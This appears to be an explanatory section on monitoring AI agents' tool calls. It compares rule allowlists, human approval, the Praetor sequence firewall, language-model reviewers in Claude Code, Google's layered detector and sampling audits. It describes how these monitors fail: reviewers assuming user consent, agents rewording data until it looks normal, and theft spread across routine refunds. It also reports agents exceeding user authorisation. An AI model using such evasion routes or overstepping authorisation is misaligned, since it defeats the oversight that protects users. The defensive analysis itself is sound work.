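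Rules fail when people write them too broadly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active users of Claude Code's command line had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which lets the agent do almost anything.

Human approval fails as a check when people stop reading the prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits Axelsson's expectation that security staff stop responding when most alarms are false. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

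### Praetor and allowed sequences

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) introduced Praetor, a firewall that learns which tool calls normally follow which. It compiles records of normal sessions into an automaton, a map of states and the permitted moves between them. Each state is a tool and up to three tools called before it. Praetor drops states with fewer than three onward moves in the training data, because it cannot set reliable limits from so few examples.

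Each move also has limits on the call's arguments. A number must fall within the range seen in training, with a margin of 5% at each end, and a category must match a stored value. For free text, Praetor measures the distance from the average embedding of the training examples, a method closely related to nearest-neighbour detection. These similarity-based checks were weaker than exact matching.

At the shop, Praetor would block a refund with no order lookup before it. It would probably allow the mistaken refund for order 5172, because the agent made its calls in the usual sequence and the amount was normal. New orders always have higher numbers, so a numeric limit on order numbers would also cause false alarms. If the highest logged number was 5200, Praetor would block calls for every order above 5460.

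Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of simulated attacks on agents. In three structured workflows, including customer service, 79.0% of attacks succeeded without a firewall and 2.2% with Praetor. Aegis, a mostly rule-based firewall that Yuan, Su and Zhao describe in *AEGIS* (2026), let through 12.8%. The gap was widest for data theft spread over several calls, where 35% of attacks got past Aegis and none got past Praetor. More attacks got past Praetor in two more open-ended scenarios, a travel planner (8.6%) and a research agent (12.6%). Praetor's average over all five scenarios was 5.6%.

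Praetor added a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call. It broke 2 of 100 normal tasks, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Most of the calls it wrongly blocked belonged to rare sequences. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools, the share of broken tasks rose to 24%. Adding 350 human-approved sequences brought it down to 3.8%. The estimated staff time for this was nearly nine hours.

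The choice of data may partly explain the low attack success rate. The attacks came from Agent Security Bench and the normal runs from another benchmark, ToolBench, so the comparison has the same weakness as Skynet's. In the customer-service workflow, 42% of the multi-step thefts also ended in a call to a tool that never appeared in the normal runs, so a list of permitted tools would have stopped them.

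*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also restricts an agent to known legitimate behaviour but, like ToolFence, it checks where each argument came from.

### A language model as reviewer

A language-model reviewer can check whether a call serves the user's request, as AlignmentCheck does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The reviewer does not read tool responses, where an attacker could plant instructions, or the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a harmful call.

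Fixed rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files. The reviewer then gives a quick yes-or-no answer on each remaining call and leans towards blocking. If it flags a call, it examines the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

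| Stages | Normal calls blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A version of the reviewer that read only tool calls missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for. A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't receive the user's request either, so it is poorly suited to making the final decision.

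When the reviewer blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can look for a safer way to continue. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually only has to retry. Returning a distance score instead would work less well, because an agent told only that its email was unusual might reword it until it resembles the logged ones and still send the same data.

### Passing unusual calls to a reviewer

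The detector could instead choose which calls the reviewer reads. If the detector passes on a share $r_1$ of harmful calls and the reviewer catches a share $r_2$ of those, then

$$\text{total recall} = r_1 r_2 \le r_1$$

Suppose a company's agents make a million calls, of which 100 are harmful. The detector passes 5% of all calls to a language-model reviewer, including 80% of the harmful ones.

| Stage | Calls | Harmful calls among them |
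|---|---|---|
| All calls | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Calls the detector passes on | 50,000 | 80 |
| Calls the reviewer flags | about 2,420 | about 71 |

The last row uses error rates from Claude Code, where the second stage cleared about 95% of the normal calls it received and kept about 89% of the harmful ones. A reviewer could make more errors on calls that a detector selected for being unusual.

The reviewer reads 50,000 calls instead of a million, and precision rises from 0.16% after the first stage to about 2.9% after review. But total recall cannot exceed 80%, because the reviewer never sees the other 20 harmful calls. The assumed 80% is also hard for a distance score to reach. By the overlap limit, a detector can catch 80% of harmful calls while flagging 5% of normal ones only if the total variation distance between normal and harmful calls is at least 0.75.

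A quick language-model filter may be a better first stage. Claude Code's filter passes on about 93% of harmful calls and 8.5% of normal ones, and it can read the user's request. No comparable figures appear to exist for a nearest-neighbour detector on tool calls. The detector makes most sense when running even a quick model on every call would cost too much.

The company can reduce the loss by sending some calls to the reviewer regardless of their distance, such as every email to an address outside the customer's account. A harmful call then escapes review only if both the rule and the detector miss it. In Dang's tests, adding Aegis to Praetor lowered the attack success rate from 2.2% to 0.8%. If the two firewalls' misses had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.3%, so attacks that got past one were more likely than average to get past the other.

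### Google's layered detector

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection also combines methods, using statistical models and a language model that acts as a judge (Kennedy and Ulander, 2026, *260 things we announced at Google Cloud Next '26*). According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it has three layers. The first uses lightweight statistical and machine-learning detectors to pick out unusual sessions, the second analyses them more closely and gives a verdict and an explanation, and the third examines individual tool calls and their arguments. Google does not specify whether the first layer uses nearest neighbours.

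The system reads logs after the agent has acted, so it adds no delay but cannot stop a call. Customers have to request access, and their logs must be in the United States.

Neither the announcement nor the overview gives a recall or false-positive rate for any layer. Google Cloud gives each anomaly a confidence score from 0 to 1, but customers cannot treat 0.9 as a 90% chance of a real problem unless someone has checked how often findings with that score are correct.

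Customers can calculate what share of sessions the first layer filters out. The interface documented in Google's *Agent Platform API . projects . locations . monitoredAgents . analyzedSessions* returns the total number of sessions, the number that language-model judges scanned and the number flagged as anomalous. If the judges scanned 5,000 of 100,000 sessions, the first layer filtered out 95%. Customers could not tell from these figures how many of the other 95,000 sessions were harmful.

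### Distance from known attacks

Nearest-neighbour search can also compare new calls with known attacks. Lin, Guo and Chen (2024), in *Intrusion Detection at Scale with the Assistance of a Command-line Language Model*, tested this on commands from about 100,000 machines in a cloud service. They trained a language model on 30 million commands and used it to embed each new one. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of known malicious commands, the score is the similarity to the closest of them:

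$$s(x) = \max_{m \in \mathcal{A}} \text{similarity}(x, m)$$

A high score now indicates danger. This avoids a problem the researchers had with an unsupervised detector, which gave high scores to unusual but harmless commands, such as one that moved a very large number of files.

The labels came from a commercial intrusion detector that missed some attacks. An ordinary nearest-neighbour vote could therefore clear a malicious command because its neighbours were attacks wrongly labelled as harmless. Comparing each command only with known malicious ones avoids this. The researchers then checked the highest-scoring commands that the detector had not flagged.

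| Method | Correct among the top 100 | Correct among the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest known attack | 97% | 57% |
| Trained classifier, one command at a time | 100% | 95% |
| Trained classifier, three commands together | 100% | 99.8% |

Similarity worked well for the closest matches but fell far behind the classifier further down the ranking. The shop can keep it up to date without retraining. Once staff confirm an attack, they can add it to the list of known attacks, and the next close copy will raise an alarm. Similarity cannot recognise an attack unlike any on the list, and it does not suit harm that looks routine. If staff added the mistaken refund for order 5172, every ordinary refund would resemble a known attack.

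### Finding rare harmless examples

Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, explain that using anomaly detection to identify malicious commands often produces too many false alarms. At Sophos, a security company, they instead used it to find rare harmless commands for training a classifier. Ordinary training data contain mostly simple, common harmless commands, so a classifier can mistake complicated ones for attacks.

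In January 2025, the team searched about 50 million different commands a day with three detectors, one of which measured distance from cluster centres. They removed near-duplicates and had OpenAI's o3-mini label the remaining anomalies as harmless or malicious. Analysts checked a week of results and found nearly all the "harmless" labels were correct. The team then added the commands labelled harmless to two sets of training data. A cheaper version searched a daily sample of 4 million commands.

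| Original source of training labels | AUROC before | With anomalies from the full search | With anomalies from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, test environments, investigations and customer data | 0.614 | 0.894 | 0.806 |
| Simple pattern-matching rules | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.708 |

These figures come from a difficult, expert-labelled test based largely on real incidents. Every classifier scored above 0.997 on an easier test, which used commands from the three weeks after training, so that test would not have revealed the problem. Gelman and Bergeron report a significant drop in false positives but do not publish the rates.

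The shop has no confirmed attacks to train a classifier on, but it does have rare harmless calls, such as those for the product-recall email and the January returns of Christmas presents. It could use these to test whether its other checks, whether rules or reviewers, block legitimate work. Staff would have to label the calls carefully, because marking an attack as harmless would lead the shop to allow similar attacks.

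### Reviewing calls that raised no alarm

Checking only flagged items can make recall look much better than it is. When Lin and colleagues compared their classifier with the commercial detector, they could not label all 10 million test commands, so they measured recall only among the commands their own classifier had flagged. Their classifier's recall on that set was 100% by definition, and they acknowledge that this method overstates recall for both systems.

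A random sample of unflagged calls avoids this bias, but it has to be large. In the two-stage example, 950,000 calls raise no alarm and 20 of them are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 19% chance of containing at least one of the 20. If the sample contained no harmful calls, the company could be 95% confident that at most about 0.03% of unflagged calls were harmful. But that could still mean up to about 285 missed calls, which would put the detector's recall at 22% instead of 80%. The company could use a sample of this size to find out that a detector misses thousands of harmful calls, but not to confirm a recall of 80%.

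Sampling sensitive tools more heavily makes better use of staff time. If call $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of selection, the estimated number of harmful calls among those that raised no alarm is

$$\hat{H} = \sum_{i\ \text{found harmful}} \frac{1}{p_i}$$

If staff read 10% of unflagged emails and 1% of other calls, such as refunds, each harmful email they find counts as 10 and each harmful refund counts as 100.

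Testers can measure recall faster with test attacks because they already know which calls are harmful. Apollo Research, a UK AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs to test Claude Code's reviewer. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. But such tests cover only attacks that somebody thought to write, whereas a random sample can also contain unexpected ones.

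Random review also makes imitation riskier. Even if staff sample only 1% of refunds, there is about a 21% chance that they will read at least one of the 23 ordinary-looking refunds someone uses to steal €900. A single email containing customer data has only a 10% chance of being read, even at the higher sampling rate.
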